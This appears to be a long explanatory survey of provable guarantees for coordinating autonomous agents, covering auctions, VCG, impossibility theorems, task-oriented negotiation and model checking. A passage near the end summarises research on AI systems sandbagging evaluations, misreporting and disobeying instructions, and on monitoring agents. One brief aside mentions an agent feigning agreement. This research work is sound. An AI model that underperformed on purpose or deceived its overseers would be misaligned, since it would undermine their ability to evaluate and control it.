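# Formal guarantees for coordination between autonomous agents: what can be proved, and for which protocols

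## What a guarantee about interacting agents consists of

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions towards a goal, usually on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. Agents have run production schedules and automated warehouses for years, mostly with one owner for all the agents in a system. Many newer ones are language-model agents, in which a large language model makes the choices, and these increasingly deal with agents that have other owners. They ask for quotes, hand over tasks, bid for work and compete for shared resources. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed that developers nonetheless test AI systems in isolation. They sorted the possible failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where nobody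 wants them to, as when sellers fix a price).

Tests reveal failures only in the situations tried. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a certain kind of failure cannot happen, provided that certain assumptions hold. Two research traditions supply such proofs. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers assume that agents are self-interested and look for rules under which their self-interest does no harm. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) credits the economists Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson with making coordination an engineering problem, in which the designer arranges incentives so that agents report honestly. In formal verification, which comes from computer science, practitioners leave motives aside. They write a specification, a precise statement of the property that a system should have, and then prove that the system has it.

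Both traditions study protocols, the rules that fix which agent may send which message, and when. The protocols that agents use in practice only settle how to deliver a message in a form that the other side can process. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the link between an agent and its tools, such as a database or a calculator. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of MCP's development kits above 400 million. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers the link between one agent and another, and more than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), A2A standardises four objects: a card that describes an agent, a task, a message, and the artifact that a task produces. A task is always in one of nine states, such as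 "working" or "completed". The other agent's reasoning stays hidden, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls "opaque execution". In an example from the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, a mechanic's agent reads a car's error codes from a scanner over MCP, then asks a parts supplier's agent over A2A whether a part is in stock. The supplier could lie about its stock even if every message conformed to both standards. Neither standard covers whether an outcome is efficient or whether anybody was honest. The latest version of A2A does have signed cards, but a signature only establishes who an agent is.

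### A delivery auction

Suppose a buyer needs a parcel delivered, and three agents can do the job: A at a cost of 4, B at 6 and C at 9. The buyer announces the job and each agent sends one sealed bid. The lowest bidder wins, and the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their costs, the job goes to A, the cheapest carrier, which receives 6 and makes a profit of 2. The order of messages is the protocol. The protocol and the rule that turns bids into a winner and a payment together make up a mechanism.

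A guarantee may cover whether the exchange of messages finishes. If C crashes and the buyer's program waits for three bids, the buyer waits forever. If each agent waits for another to bid first, the result is a deadlock, a state in which agents wait for one another and none can proceed. "The auction eventually ends" is a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens. "The buyer never announces two winners" is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. A log of one bad run is enough to refute a safety property, but no finite log can refute a liveness property, because the missing bid might still arrive after the log ends.

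Bidding honestly, at 4, is A's dominant strategy in this auction, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever B and C do. This is because A's bid affects whether A wins but not how much A then receives. A mechanism is strategy-proof when no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

Suppose instead that the winner receives its own bid, bids are whole numbers, and A wins ties. Bids of 6 from A, 6 from B and 9 from C are then an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. A would lose the job at 7 and earn less at 5, and B could win only by bidding below its cost. But 6 is the right bid for A only because B bids 6, and if B bid 8, A should bid 8 too. An equilibrium therefore requires more of the agents than a dominant strategy does, because A has to guess B's bid correctly.

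Because the bids are sealed, the buyer can cheat by telling A that the second-lowest bid was 4.50 and keeping the other 1.50. A could not detect this from its own records.

The agents might not follow the rules. A language-model agent might bid 5 because its instructions mention leaving a margin, even though bidding higher can only lose it work. A might also pay B to bid 9, which would raise the amount A receives from 6 to 9 and give the two of them an extra 3 to share. Strategy-proofness does not rule this out, because it covers only an agent that misreports alone.

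A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to the others. An auction that always finishes on time may still reward bidders who lie, and one that rewards honest bidding may still let the buyer keep the difference.

### The four parts

Guarantees in both traditions have the same form: for all agents in a given class, in all environments in a given class, this protocol has this property. In symbols, with 𝒜 for the class of agents, ℰ for the class of environments, P for the protocol and φ for the property,

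∀a ∈ 𝒜, ∀e ∈ ℰ: P(a, e) ⊨ φ

where a stands for a whole group of agents and ⊨ reads "satisfies". The environment is everything outside the agents' control, such as whether messages arrive. For the auction, with a deadline for bids added, three of the questions turn into guarantees as follows.

| Question | Agents | Environments | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it finish? | Any bidders at all, and a buyer whose program follows the protocol | The buyer's clock works | The buyer eventually announces a result |
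| Does honesty pay? | Bidders that know their own cost, care only about their own profit and act alone | Bids stay sealed, and the buyer applies the payment rule | No bid earns an agent more than bidding its cost |
| Can the buyer cheat? | Bidders that check the published bids against their own, and any buyer | The buyer must publish every bid and cannot invent bidders | An underpayment always comes to light |

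The table has no row for whether the agents follow the rules, that is, whether A, B and C belong to the class in the second column. No proof about the protocol can settle that, so it requires evidence about the agents themselves.

These statements are strong because they cover all cases in a class, which also makes them hard to prove. A researcher who cannot prove a result for a wide class can weaken the statement in any of the four places, and recent papers include examples of each.

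A social law is a set of restrictions on what agents may do, such as a rule that everyone drives on the left. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) uses such laws to guarantee each agent a certain level of success while it plans only for itself, even where chance affects the results of its actions. Checking a law requires every agent's optimal value function, or at least a good approximation. This function gives the best total reward the agent can expect from each state. The requirement is reasonable for warehouse robots with numerical goals, but much harder to meet for an agent whose goal is described in a paragraph of English.

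*Narrower environments.* In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), agents back their proposals with reasons, written in a fixed format, that an auditing agent can check. The model covers a single encounter and assumes that an audit always finds the unambiguous truth. Real financial negotiations usually repeat, as the paper acknowledges, and the truth may be ambiguous or become known only after the decision.

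The same paper lets agents state only simple numerical and categorical bounds, so they cannot make an offer such as "I will accept this risk if the other party covers that one." The delivery auction is even more restrictive. Each agent submits one number and cannot haggle, which is a large part of why it is possible to prove anything about the auction.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a way to certify a narrower property, namely that two agents use a term in the same way. Each certificate covers a single term, so two agents can be certified on "high" and on "risk" and still disagree about what is "high-risk". An agent could also, in principle, feign agreement to exploit the difference later.

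These papers state their restrictions clearly, and narrowness is not a flaw in a theorem. But anyone who wants to use the theorem has to work out whether those restrictions fit their case. A proof about one-off sealed bids suits bidding for a parcel, but it may be of little use for a supply contract that the same firms renegotiate every month.

### What a proof can miss

A proof is about a model, a simplified mathematical description of the system, and its conclusion applies to the real system only as far as the model matches it. *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) shows how easily a model can fail to match, using a robot whose whole program is seven short rules. The robot works on a grid where some cells contain rubbish and some have bins. It records how much rubbish is in each cell, inspects the cells it does not know about, picks up the rubbish it finds and carries it to a bin.

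To prove that the robot eventually finishes, Winikoff assigned a number to every state: the total rubbish on the record, with each unknown cell counting as one more than the largest amount possible, plus half of whatever the robot is carrying. Inspecting a cell lowers the number. So does picking up rubbish, because each unit carried counts for half, and so does emptying the load into a bin. Moving doesn't change the number, but the robot never makes two moves in a row. The number therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero, when the record shows a clean grid and the robot is carrying nothing.

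Many liveness proofs work this way, but this one depended on two unstated assumptions, that the record was accurate and that the grid had a bin. Winikoff ran the program from 35,840,000 starting positions on a two-by-two grid, including positions in which the record was wrong. Where the record showed rubbish that was not there, the robot picked up nothing, the number did not fall, and the robot kept trying forever. Where the record showed a dirty cell as clean, the robot stopped with rubbish still lying there. A hundred random tests were enough to expose both failures.

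The early stop is partly a fault in the specification, which required the record to be clean, although the owner wanted the ground to be clean. Engineers separate verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks the specification against what people need. Even a flawless proof contributes only to verification. The right specification is often hard to write. "The robot eventually succeeds" is too weak for a user who needs the job done today, and too strong if a blocked path makes success impossible. "The robot succeeds whenever success is possible" can also be too strong. In Winikoff's example, an agent has one chance to choose between two closed doors, one of which has a prize behind it. Some action would win the prize, but the agent has no way to know which.

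Verification may address only a small part of the risk. Winikoff cites Donald MacKenzie's count of roughly 1,100 accidental deaths from computer failures up to 1992. Software errors caused no more than 3 percent of them, and faulty interaction between people and computers caused over 90 percent. The figures are old and do not concern agents, so the proportions may not carry over, but they are a reason not to assume that a system is safe because its program is correct.

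Winikoff judged the state of the art in assuring agent systems "still somewhat limited", and described one leading group's verified programs as "toy" programs. The example was a six-line contract net with three agents. In a contract net, one agent announces a task and others bid for it, much as in the delivery auction.

The complaint still holds in 2026. *MPAC* (2026) describes a new protocol for agents that answer to different principals. Its designers wrote out full transition tables for its three state machines and ran adversarial tests on two implementations, but they list the lack of formal verification of the machines as a limitation. Language-model agents also make the specification problem worse. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) takes up an argument by Stoica and colleagues that ambiguity is the basic bottleneck, because an agent that works from a natural-language prompt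 often has neither a clear statement of its task nor a test for whether it has succeeded, and without those there is no property φ to prove. Methods that would put numerical bounds on the likelihood of a given behaviour are neither common nor practical for the most capable language models.

One attempt to change this is *Scaling Trust*, a funding programme from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has nearly £50m for work on agents that coordinate securely, and one of its three tracks funds theory to move the field "from empirical to theory-driven guarantees". The programme's thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), separates coordination from the agents' intelligence and alignment, and proposes to make progress even with agents that are "stupid" and "misaligned". The programme thus aims to cover a very wide class of agents, using cryptography and secure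 hardware in the protocol to compensate for what can't be assumed about them.

The thesis compares AI security to security before modern cryptography, when the field lacked the definitions that a proof needs. Its model is Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which turned a collection of working tricks into a discipline. The document sets out these aims and lists open questions rather than theorems. Its February 2026 revision removed "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar of the research agenda, so whether agents benefit from being honest is now less central to the programme than whether an attacker can break in.

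## Theorems about incentives and the settings they cover

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in the delivery auction, and the proof is short. Let a carrier's cost be c, and let m be the lowest bid among its rivals. If the carrier bids below m, it wins and receives m, so its profit is m − c. If it bids above m, it loses and earns nothing. Its bid determines only which of these two results it gets.

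If the carrier bids more than c, the result differs from that of an honest bid only when m falls between c and the bid, and the carrier then misses a job that would have earned it m − c. If it bids less than c, the result differs only when m falls between the bid and c, and the carrier then wins a job that pays less than it costs.

For A, m is 6. Any bid below 6 wins the job and earns a profit of 2, and any bid above 6 loses both. B could win by bidding 3, but it would receive 4 for work that costs it 6. The proof does not depend on the rivals' costs or honesty. William Vickrey introduced the auction in 1961, and Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, applied the same reasoning to a seller who trades through a broker.

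### Several jobs at once

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended Vickrey's idea to choices among any list of outcomes, and the result is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Suppose the buyer has two jobs, x and y, and the carriers have these costs:

| Carrier | x alone | y alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 18 |

B's van can do both jobs in one trip, whereas A would need a second vehicle. Each carrier reports all three of its costs, and the buyer picks the assignment with the lowest total. Giving both jobs to B costs 10, while the best split, with one job each, costs 11, so B does both.

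The buyer pays each carrier the amount by which that carrier's presence reduces the cost of everyone else's work. In symbols, let k* be the chosen assignment and ĉⱼ(k) the cost that agent j reports for its part of assignment k. Then

payment to i = (lowest total cost without i) − Σ_{j≠i} ĉⱼ(k*)

The cheapest assignment would cost 12 if B did not take part. When B wins the job, the other carriers do nothing, so their cost is 0. B therefore receives 12 − 0 = 12 and makes a profit of 2, while A and C receive nothing. With a single job, the rule amounts to paying the winner the second-lowest bid.

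To see why honesty is a dominant strategy, subtract agent i's true cost cᵢ(k*) from its payment:

profit of i = (lowest total cost without i) − [cᵢ(k*) + Σ_{j≠i} ĉⱼ(k*)]

Agent i cannot influence the term in round brackets. It wants the term in square brackets to be as small as possible, and this is the sum that the buyer minimises if the agent reports its true costs. A lie can only make the buyer minimise a different sum, which cannot raise the agent's profit. If B claims that both jobs together cost it 13, the buyer splits them at a total cost of 11, and B's profit falls from 2 to 1. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016) produced the first machine-checked proof of this theorem in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*.

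### What the proofs leave out

Both proofs assume that each agent knows its own costs and wants only to maximise its profit, which is payment minus cost. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. An agent does not have them if it has a fixed budget, gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target, or wants to hurt its rivals. For example, B loses the single-job auction anyway, so a spiteful B can bid 4.50 at no cost to itself and cut A's payment from 6 to 4.50.

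The result also assumes that the agents act alone. If A pays B to overbid, the deal costs B nothing, because B would have lost with an honest bid too. Even if B bids 20, A receives at most 9, because C bid 9. If C joins the deal, the only limit is the most the buyer is willing to pay.

With two jobs, collusion can also change who does the work. Suppose A claims that x costs it 0, C claims that y costs it 0, and they don't change their other reports. The buyer gives x to A and y to C, and under the rule pays them 6 and 7. A makes 2 and C loses 1, so A can compensate C and both gain. The work costs 12 when B could have done it for 10, and the buyer pays 13 instead of 12. Neither A nor C could have profited from lying alone, so the rule is still strategy-proof.

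The last assumption is that the auction is an isolated event. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, points out that the model has to contain the whole interaction, so that no agent can pay or harm another afterwards. Li also notes that dominant strategies typically disappear when the same players repeat a game. If the buyer holds the delivery auction every week, A's honest bid of 4 shows the buyer how little A would accept, and the buyer might set a maximum price of 4.50 the following week. A then has a reason to bid higher from the start. The theorem therefore does not cover agents that trade with one another continuously, as many newer ones do, unless something prevents one round from influencing the next.

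### Choosing without money

VCG relies mainly on payments to make honest reporting each agent's best strategy, but many decisions among agents involve no payments. Suppose five agents must agree on one of three warehouses, north, centre or south, and the warehouse with the most votes wins, with ties going to north. Two agents vote north and two vote south. The fifth likes centre best, then south, then north. An honest vote for centre leaves north and south tied, so north wins, and the fifth agent does better by voting south.

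Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about voting rules that use no chance or payments, let agents rank the outcomes in any order, and have at least three outcomes that can occur. The only strategy-proof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one fixed agent always gets its favourite of the possible outcomes.

The proof starts from a consequence of strategy-proofness. Suppose the outcome is x, and one agent changes its ranking without moving x below anything it previously ranked lower. The outcome must still be x. If it became y, the agent would gain by lying either before or after the change, depending on which of the two it prefers. Now put x last in every agent's ranking and move it to the top of one ranking after another. The outcome is something else at the start and x at the end, so it must switch to x at some agent's turn. Rearranging the other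 agents' rankings, with the help of a third outcome, shows that this agent gets x whenever it ranks x first. Every outcome has such an agent, and it must be the same agent for all of them, since two agents with different favourites cannot both get their first choice.

The condition of at least three outcomes matters, because majority voting between two outcomes is strategy-proof. The freedom to rank outcomes in any order matters too. Suppose five agents each name a preferred delivery hour, and each likes an hour less the further it is from its own. If the buyer chooses the middle of the five hours, no agent gains by lying. An agent that wants an earlier hour can change the result only by naming an hour later than the chosen one, which moves the result further from the hour it wants. In VCG, the restriction on preferences comes from money, because the designer knows in advance that every agent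 prefers more of it.

### One buyer and one seller

Money does not solve everything either. In the delivery auction the buyer takes whatever price comes out, so only the carriers have anything to hide. Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a seller and a buyer who each have a private value for one object. Each knows only the range and the probabilities of the other's value. An ideal mechanism would have these properties:

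- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value.
- Nobody outside subsidises the trade.
- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

If the two ranges overlap and every value within each range is possible, no mechanism has all four. This result covers haggling of any length and kind, by an argument called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining protocol, a program could ask both traders for their values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. If a trader could gain by lying to the program, that trader's original strategy would not have been its best one. Every equilibrium therefore has a counterpart in which the traders report their values honestly, and proving the theorem for those counterparts is enough.

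VCG shows where the money runs out. Applied to this trade, it charges the buyer the seller's value and pays the seller the buyer's value. If these are 0.3 and 0.8, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and someone has to find the missing 0.5, which is the entire gain from the trade. Other payment rules might conceivably need less. Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled this out by showing that honesty fixes how a trader's expected profit changes with its value. A seller whose value is slightly lower could always copy one whose value is slightly higher, so it must earn more, at a rate equal to its probability of selling. Adding up these profits for both sides gives more than trade produces. With F₁ and F₂ for the probabilities that the seller's and the buyer's values lie below a given number, the smallest sufficient subsidy is

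∫ F₁(t) (1 − F₂(t)) dt

taken over the range where the two sets of values overlap. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy is 1/6, and so is the total expected gain from trade.

Without a subsidy, the best mechanism in this uniform case allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Its expected gains from trade are 9/64, about 84 percent of the possible 1/6. An ordinary bargaining game can achieve this. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value v asks for ⅔v + ¼ and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12. A seller at 0.5 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer at 0.7 offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though both could have gained.

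This equilibrium requires each trader to have correct beliefs about the other. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) compares it with a fixed price of 1/2 that each side can accept or reject. The fixed price is strategy-proof and yields 1/8, which is 75 percent of the possible gain. This is 9 percentage points less than the equilibrium achieves, but the fixed price may well be the better choice for two agents that know little about each other, because it removes all guessing. The paper also proves that whenever both values come from the same distribution, a price equal to the distribution's mean captures at least half of the possible gain.

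Until this year, no one knew how much the best mechanism can lose in general. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) proves that it captures at least half of the possible gain for any two independent distributions, and that no higher fraction holds for all of them. Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved the first guarantee of a fixed fraction, about 12 percent, in 2022. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the bound of one half to a broad class of markets where the traders' values have several dimensions.

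The impossibility theorem does not cover every setting. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, but this efficiency is lost if the values in between have any probability. Garratt and Pycia showed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the theorem also depends on quasilinear preferences, and that two traders can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk. They also cite a series of results in which the efficiency losses vanish as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

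### Bundles and the limits of computation

VCG also requires the buyer to find the cheapest assignment. With two jobs and three carriers there were only nine to compare, but with 30 jobs and ten carriers there are 10³⁰. Rothkopf, Pekeč and Harstad (1998) showed in *Computationally Manageable Combinational Auctions* that choosing the winners is NP-hard when agents bid for bundles. So a method that is fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The problem is hard because bundles overlap, so accepting one bid rules out others. Dynamic programming avoids comparing every assignment, but the number of steps can still grow as 3ᵐ for m jobs, which is about 200 trillion for 30 jobs. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real auctions are easier. For instance, if the jobs lie along a single road and carriers bid only for unbroken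 stretches of it, a computer can find the winners quickly.

Even a buyer with unlimited computing power would have to learn the costs first. Thirty jobs form more than a billion bundles, and a carrier may have a different cost for each. Nisan and Segal (2006) showed in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that, in general, no series of questions can find the best allocation with far fewer answers, even if all agents are honest. Suppose two agents are dividing some items, and every division has the same total value. If one agent's value for a single bundle rises slightly, the division that gives it that bundle becomes the best. The protocol therefore cannot skip any bundle, because it might miss the one whose value rose. Nisan and Segal proved that the number of bits communicated must grow exponentially with the number of items, even if the aim is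 only to guarantee a better result than selling everything as one lot.

They also found cases that need much less communication. If the items are identical, the agents can get as close as they like to the best division with a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the number of items. If the items are substitutes in a certain strict sense, one price per item is enough. A designer therefore has to know something about the agents' preferences in advance, and the guarantee covers fewer kinds of agents.

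Accepting an approximate answer to get around both problems can make lying profitable. Suppose the buyer saves time by giving x to the cheapest carrier for x, and then y to whichever carrier adds least to the total. With the costs in the table, A gets x at 4 and B gets y at 7, for a total of 11, which is slightly above the best possible 10. The buyer keeps the VCG payments but uses the shortcut to calculate them. The shortcut gives a total of 12 without B, so B receives 12 − 4 = 8 and makes a profit of 1. If B falsely claims that x costs it 3 and that both jobs together cost it 7, the shortcut gives B both jobs. B then receives 12 and its true cost is 10, so its profit doubles to 2.

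B's lie corrects the buyer's mistake. The proof for VCG assumes that the buyer minimises the total reported cost. If the buyer doesn't, agents can have a reason to misreport their costs so that the buyer chooses a cheaper allocation. Some approximations do preserve honesty, but the designer has to build them to do so. When each agent reports a single number and either wins or loses, the condition is that lowering a bid never makes a winning carrier lose, and that each winner is paid the highest bid with which it would still have won.

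### Agents that trade tasks

Computer scientists took up the same questions for programs in the 1990s. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin argued that designers of software agents with different owners should agree on negotiation rules under which no agent gains by lying. Their simplest setting is the task-oriented domain. Each agent starts with a set of tasks, and any agent can do any task. A function c, the same for all agents, gives the cost of doing a set of tasks together. The agents may redistribute the tasks but do not pay one another. If they fail to agree, each does its original tasks.

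Suppose two carriers, A and B, share a depot on a straight road, and each wants to minimize the distance it drives, including the return trip. A has one parcel for a house 3 km to the east and another for a house 1 km to the west. B has one parcel, for a house 4 km to the east. Alone, each would drive 8 km. It makes sense for one carrier to deliver both eastern parcels (8 km) and the other to deliver the western one (2 km). Neither has a better claim to the short trip, so they toss a coin, and A's expected distance is 5 km.

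A can do better by not declaring the western parcel, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin called a hidden task. A then appears to have a single delivery, 3 km to the east. B has to drive past that house anyway, and A would not agree to drive 8 km when its declared work takes 6, so B takes both eastern parcels. A secretly drives 2 km to deliver the western parcel. A's expected distance falls from 5 km to 2, and B's rises from 5 km to 8.

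An agent can also invent tasks. A phantom task does not exist, so the other agent discovers the lie if it is assigned the task and asks for the parcel. A decoy task is an invented task that the agent can produce if challenged, such as an empty box addressed to a distant house.

Whether lies pay depends on the kind of deal that the rules allow and on the shape of c. Suppose one carrier does all the work, and a lottery decides which. To divide the saving equally, the rules set the probability that A does everything at

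p = ½ + (c_A − c_B) / 2C

where c_A and c_B are the costs of the agents' own declared tasks and C is the cost of all the tasks together. Honest reports give p = ½, and A expects to drive 5 km. If A hides the western parcel, p falls to ⅜, but A still has to make the hidden delivery whenever B wins the rest. Its expected distance is 5 km again, so in this example the lottery removes the gain.

Under the lottery, an agent does not gain by inventing tasks in any concave domain. A domain is subadditive if the cost of doing two sets of tasks together never exceeds the cost of doing them separately, which is what makes cooperation worthwhile. It is concave if, in addition, an extra task never adds more to the cost of a large load than to the cost of a smaller load within it. Parcel rounds on roads without loops are concave, because an extra house adds only the stretches of road that the van does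 not already cover. In a concave domain, an invented task adds at least as much to A's own declared cost as to the joint cost. The lottery then becomes more likely to assign everything to A, which ends up with more work. If A invents a delivery 2 km to the west, its probability of doing everything rises from ½ to 7/12. In a domain that is subadditive but not concave, an invented task might add little to A's own cost and a lot to the joint cost, and A can then gain from the lie.

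All of this requires the agents to share one known cost function, as two vans of the same model from the same depot might. Carriers with different fleets do not share one, so the delivery auction, in which costs are private, models them better.

### Honesty that agents can recognise

A dominant strategy helps an agent little if the agent does not recognize it. Barthe and colleagues cite evidence that nearly 20 percent of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences in a system that matches Israeli psychology students to graduate programmes, although honesty is a dominant strategy there. Officials told parents in Denver and New Orleans to rank schools in their true order of preference, but few believed the advice.

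Li proposed a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative, judging both from the earliest moment when the two strategies call for different actions. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

The sealed-bid delivery auction fails this test. At worst, A loses and earns nothing by bidding its cost of 4, while at best it wins and receives much more than 4 by bidding 5. Bidding 4 is still the better choice, but A can see this only by going through the possible rival bids one at a time, as the proof at the start of this section does. Now suppose the buyer announces a price of 12 and lowers it step by step, with carriers dropping out until one is left. C leaves when the price falls below 9, B leaves at 6, and A wins at about 6 as before. At a price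 of 8, A can compare its options directly, because dropping out earns nothing and staying in until the price reaches 4 earns nothing at worst.

Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when an agent that cannot reason case by case can still recognise it as dominant. The outcomes achievable with obviously dominant strategies are also exactly those an auctioneer can deliver when each agent can hold it only to what that agent observes, so the standard is relevant when the auctioneer may be dishonest. The standard is demanding. When each agent either wins or loses, as with a single delivery job, essentially the only mechanisms that meet it are auctions with a moving price. Top trading cycles, a well-known method of exchanging goods without money, has no version with obviously dominant strategies when there are three or more agents.

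To test whether the distinction matters to people, Li ran an experiment in 2015 with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Some groups bid for money prizes in sealed-bid second-price auctions, and others in auctions with a rising price. Standard theory predicts the same prices in both. The final price was within $2 of the prediction 31 percentage points more often in the rising-price auctions than in the sealed-bid ones. The average error was $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with the rising price over the first five rounds, and $4.99 and $1.77 over the next five. For comparison, a winner who plays perfectly can expect a profit of about $4.

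Li then repeated the comparison with an unfamiliar version of each auction, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by an unknown amount, and the gap was almost as large. In a final task, four people shared out four prizes in order of priority. The outcome differed from that of honest play in 36 percent of games when they submitted ranked lists, and in 7 percent when they took turns picking from the remaining prizes. When another 404 people played this game once, for stakes twelve times as high, the figures were 40 and 8 percent.

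The auction results are harder to interpret than those for the prizes because bidders in the rising-price auction also saw how many rivals remained, which the theory treats as irrelevant. Later laboratory work with intermediate formats attributed most of the improvement to that display and to watching the price move, and little to the step-by-step bidding that makes the strategy obvious. People do make fewer mistakes in such auctions, but Li's definition may not explain why. None of this shows how language models bid, which is a separate experimental question.

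### Theory for AI agents

Several works from 2026 examine assumptions that AI agents are likely to violate, such as the assumption that an agent knows its own costs. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) proves that standard truthful auctions, including VCG, fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the prompt. If a carrier's agent puts the cost of a job at 4 under one wording of the request and at 5 under another, it has no single true cost to report. Guo also gives a positive result for obviously strategy-proof mechanisms.

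*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops the assumption that the designer knows roughly what the agents want and can do. In its model, an agent's private information includes its preferences, its available actions and what it knows about the world. The agent acts after it reports, so the mechanism has to make it both report honestly and follow instructions. The mechanism also has to deter the agent from misreporting and then disobeying the instruction it receives.

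Bergemann and colleagues study sandbagging, where an AI system deliberately underperforms in an evaluation that the designer uses to decide what the system may do. The problem is tractable because a system can hide a skill by failing a test on purpose but cannot pass without the skill. The result depends on how capability and alignment are related. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can do as well as if it knew both. If they are more biased, the designer learns nothing useful from the evaluation and can do no better than give every system the same permissions.

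With several agents, the designer can ask each one about the others and reward accurate answers. If agents with different characteristics also have different beliefs about their peers, the designer can bring about any outcome. This requires free and unlimited rewards, which is plausible when a firm controls its own agents and the reward is a number in a training run. A buyer negotiating with another company's carrier agent cannot set that agent's training rewards and has to pay money instead. Bergemann and colleagues call the result a benchmark. They also assume that the designer commits to the mechanism in advance, that the agents behave as if they had coherent preferences, and that no agent can fake a capability. They prove that good behaviour is an equilibrium but do not rule out other equilibria in which the agents behave badly.

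That model covers a single encounter. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends it to relationships in which the agent's private information changes over time. The designer can then reward good behaviour now with wider permissions later. Tian distinguishes what an agent can do from what the designer authorises it to do, and derives the gap between the best feasible plan and the ideal. In one worked case, part of the gap comes from what the agent knew at the outset and shrinks steadily as that information goes out of date. Another part comes from actions the designer cannot observe, and it need not shrink. Better monitoring gives the designer more options, but telling the agent everything the monitoring reveals is not always best.

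Tian's framework models repetition, which was one of the things that made the simple auction fail. It requires the designer to commit at the start to a plan for every possible history. It also takes the monitoring technology as given, and its formulas for the best plan again require quasilinear preferences. The commitment may be the hardest of these conditions to meet in practice. Suppose a buyer promises a carrier's agent more work next year in return for honest reports today. Once the buyer has the reports, it will be tempted to use them to bargain the price down.

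## Why checking agents in general is computationally out of reach

Each theorem in the last section covers one mechanism or one kind of setting, and a person had to find the proof. A designer with a new protocol would rather have a program check whether the protocol meets a given specification. Model checking does this by searching a model's whole state space, the set of all configurations the modelled system can be in, for a violation of the specification.

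The difficulty is the size of the state space. Suppose each agent can be in one of 20 local states, such as "waiting for a job" or "bid sent". Three agents then have 20³ = 8,000 joint states, which a laptop can search in a moment. Seven agents have 1.28 billion, and twenty have about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need more than three billion years to check all the joint states of twenty agents. This growth, known as state explosion, affects all kinds of software. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman point out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* that the number of states is typically exponential in the length of the system's description.

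Even a single language-model agent is too large to search. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 100,000 of them, it has about 10^470,000 possible inputs. A model checker therefore has to leave out the language model and assume that the agent may send any message the protocol permits. This simplification is sound for safety properties, because if no sequence of permitted messages leads to two winners, no language model can cause two winners either. But the result can no longer depend on the agent being competent or cooperative, and many liveness properties fail if even one agent is free to stay silent.

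### What a group of agents can bring about

When an agent might do anything, it makes sense to ask what the others can achieve regardless. Alur and colleagues designed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) for such questions. The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ means that the agents in the group G have strategies that together guarantee φ, whatever everyone else does. With ◇ for "eventually", one property of the delivery auction is

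⟨⟨buyer⟩⟩ ◇ announced

or in words, the buyer can make sure that it eventually announces a result. This is true if the protocol sets a deadline for bids. It is false if the buyer has to wait for three bids, because C can stay silent forever. The weaker formula ⟨⟨buyer, A, B, C⟩⟩ ◇ announced still holds in that case, since all four can cooperate. Earlier temporal logics could express only the extremes, namely that some run of the system leads to an announcement or that every run does.

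A model for ATL lists the states, the moves open to each agent in each state, and the next state for every combination of moves. To check the formula, a program starts with the set of states in which the buyer has announced a result. It then adds every state in which the buyer has a move that leads into the set whatever the carriers choose, and repeats this until the set stops growing. In the auction with a deadline, it first adds the states in which the deadline has just passed, then those one clock tick earlier, and so on back to the start. The formula holds if the auction's first state is in the final set.

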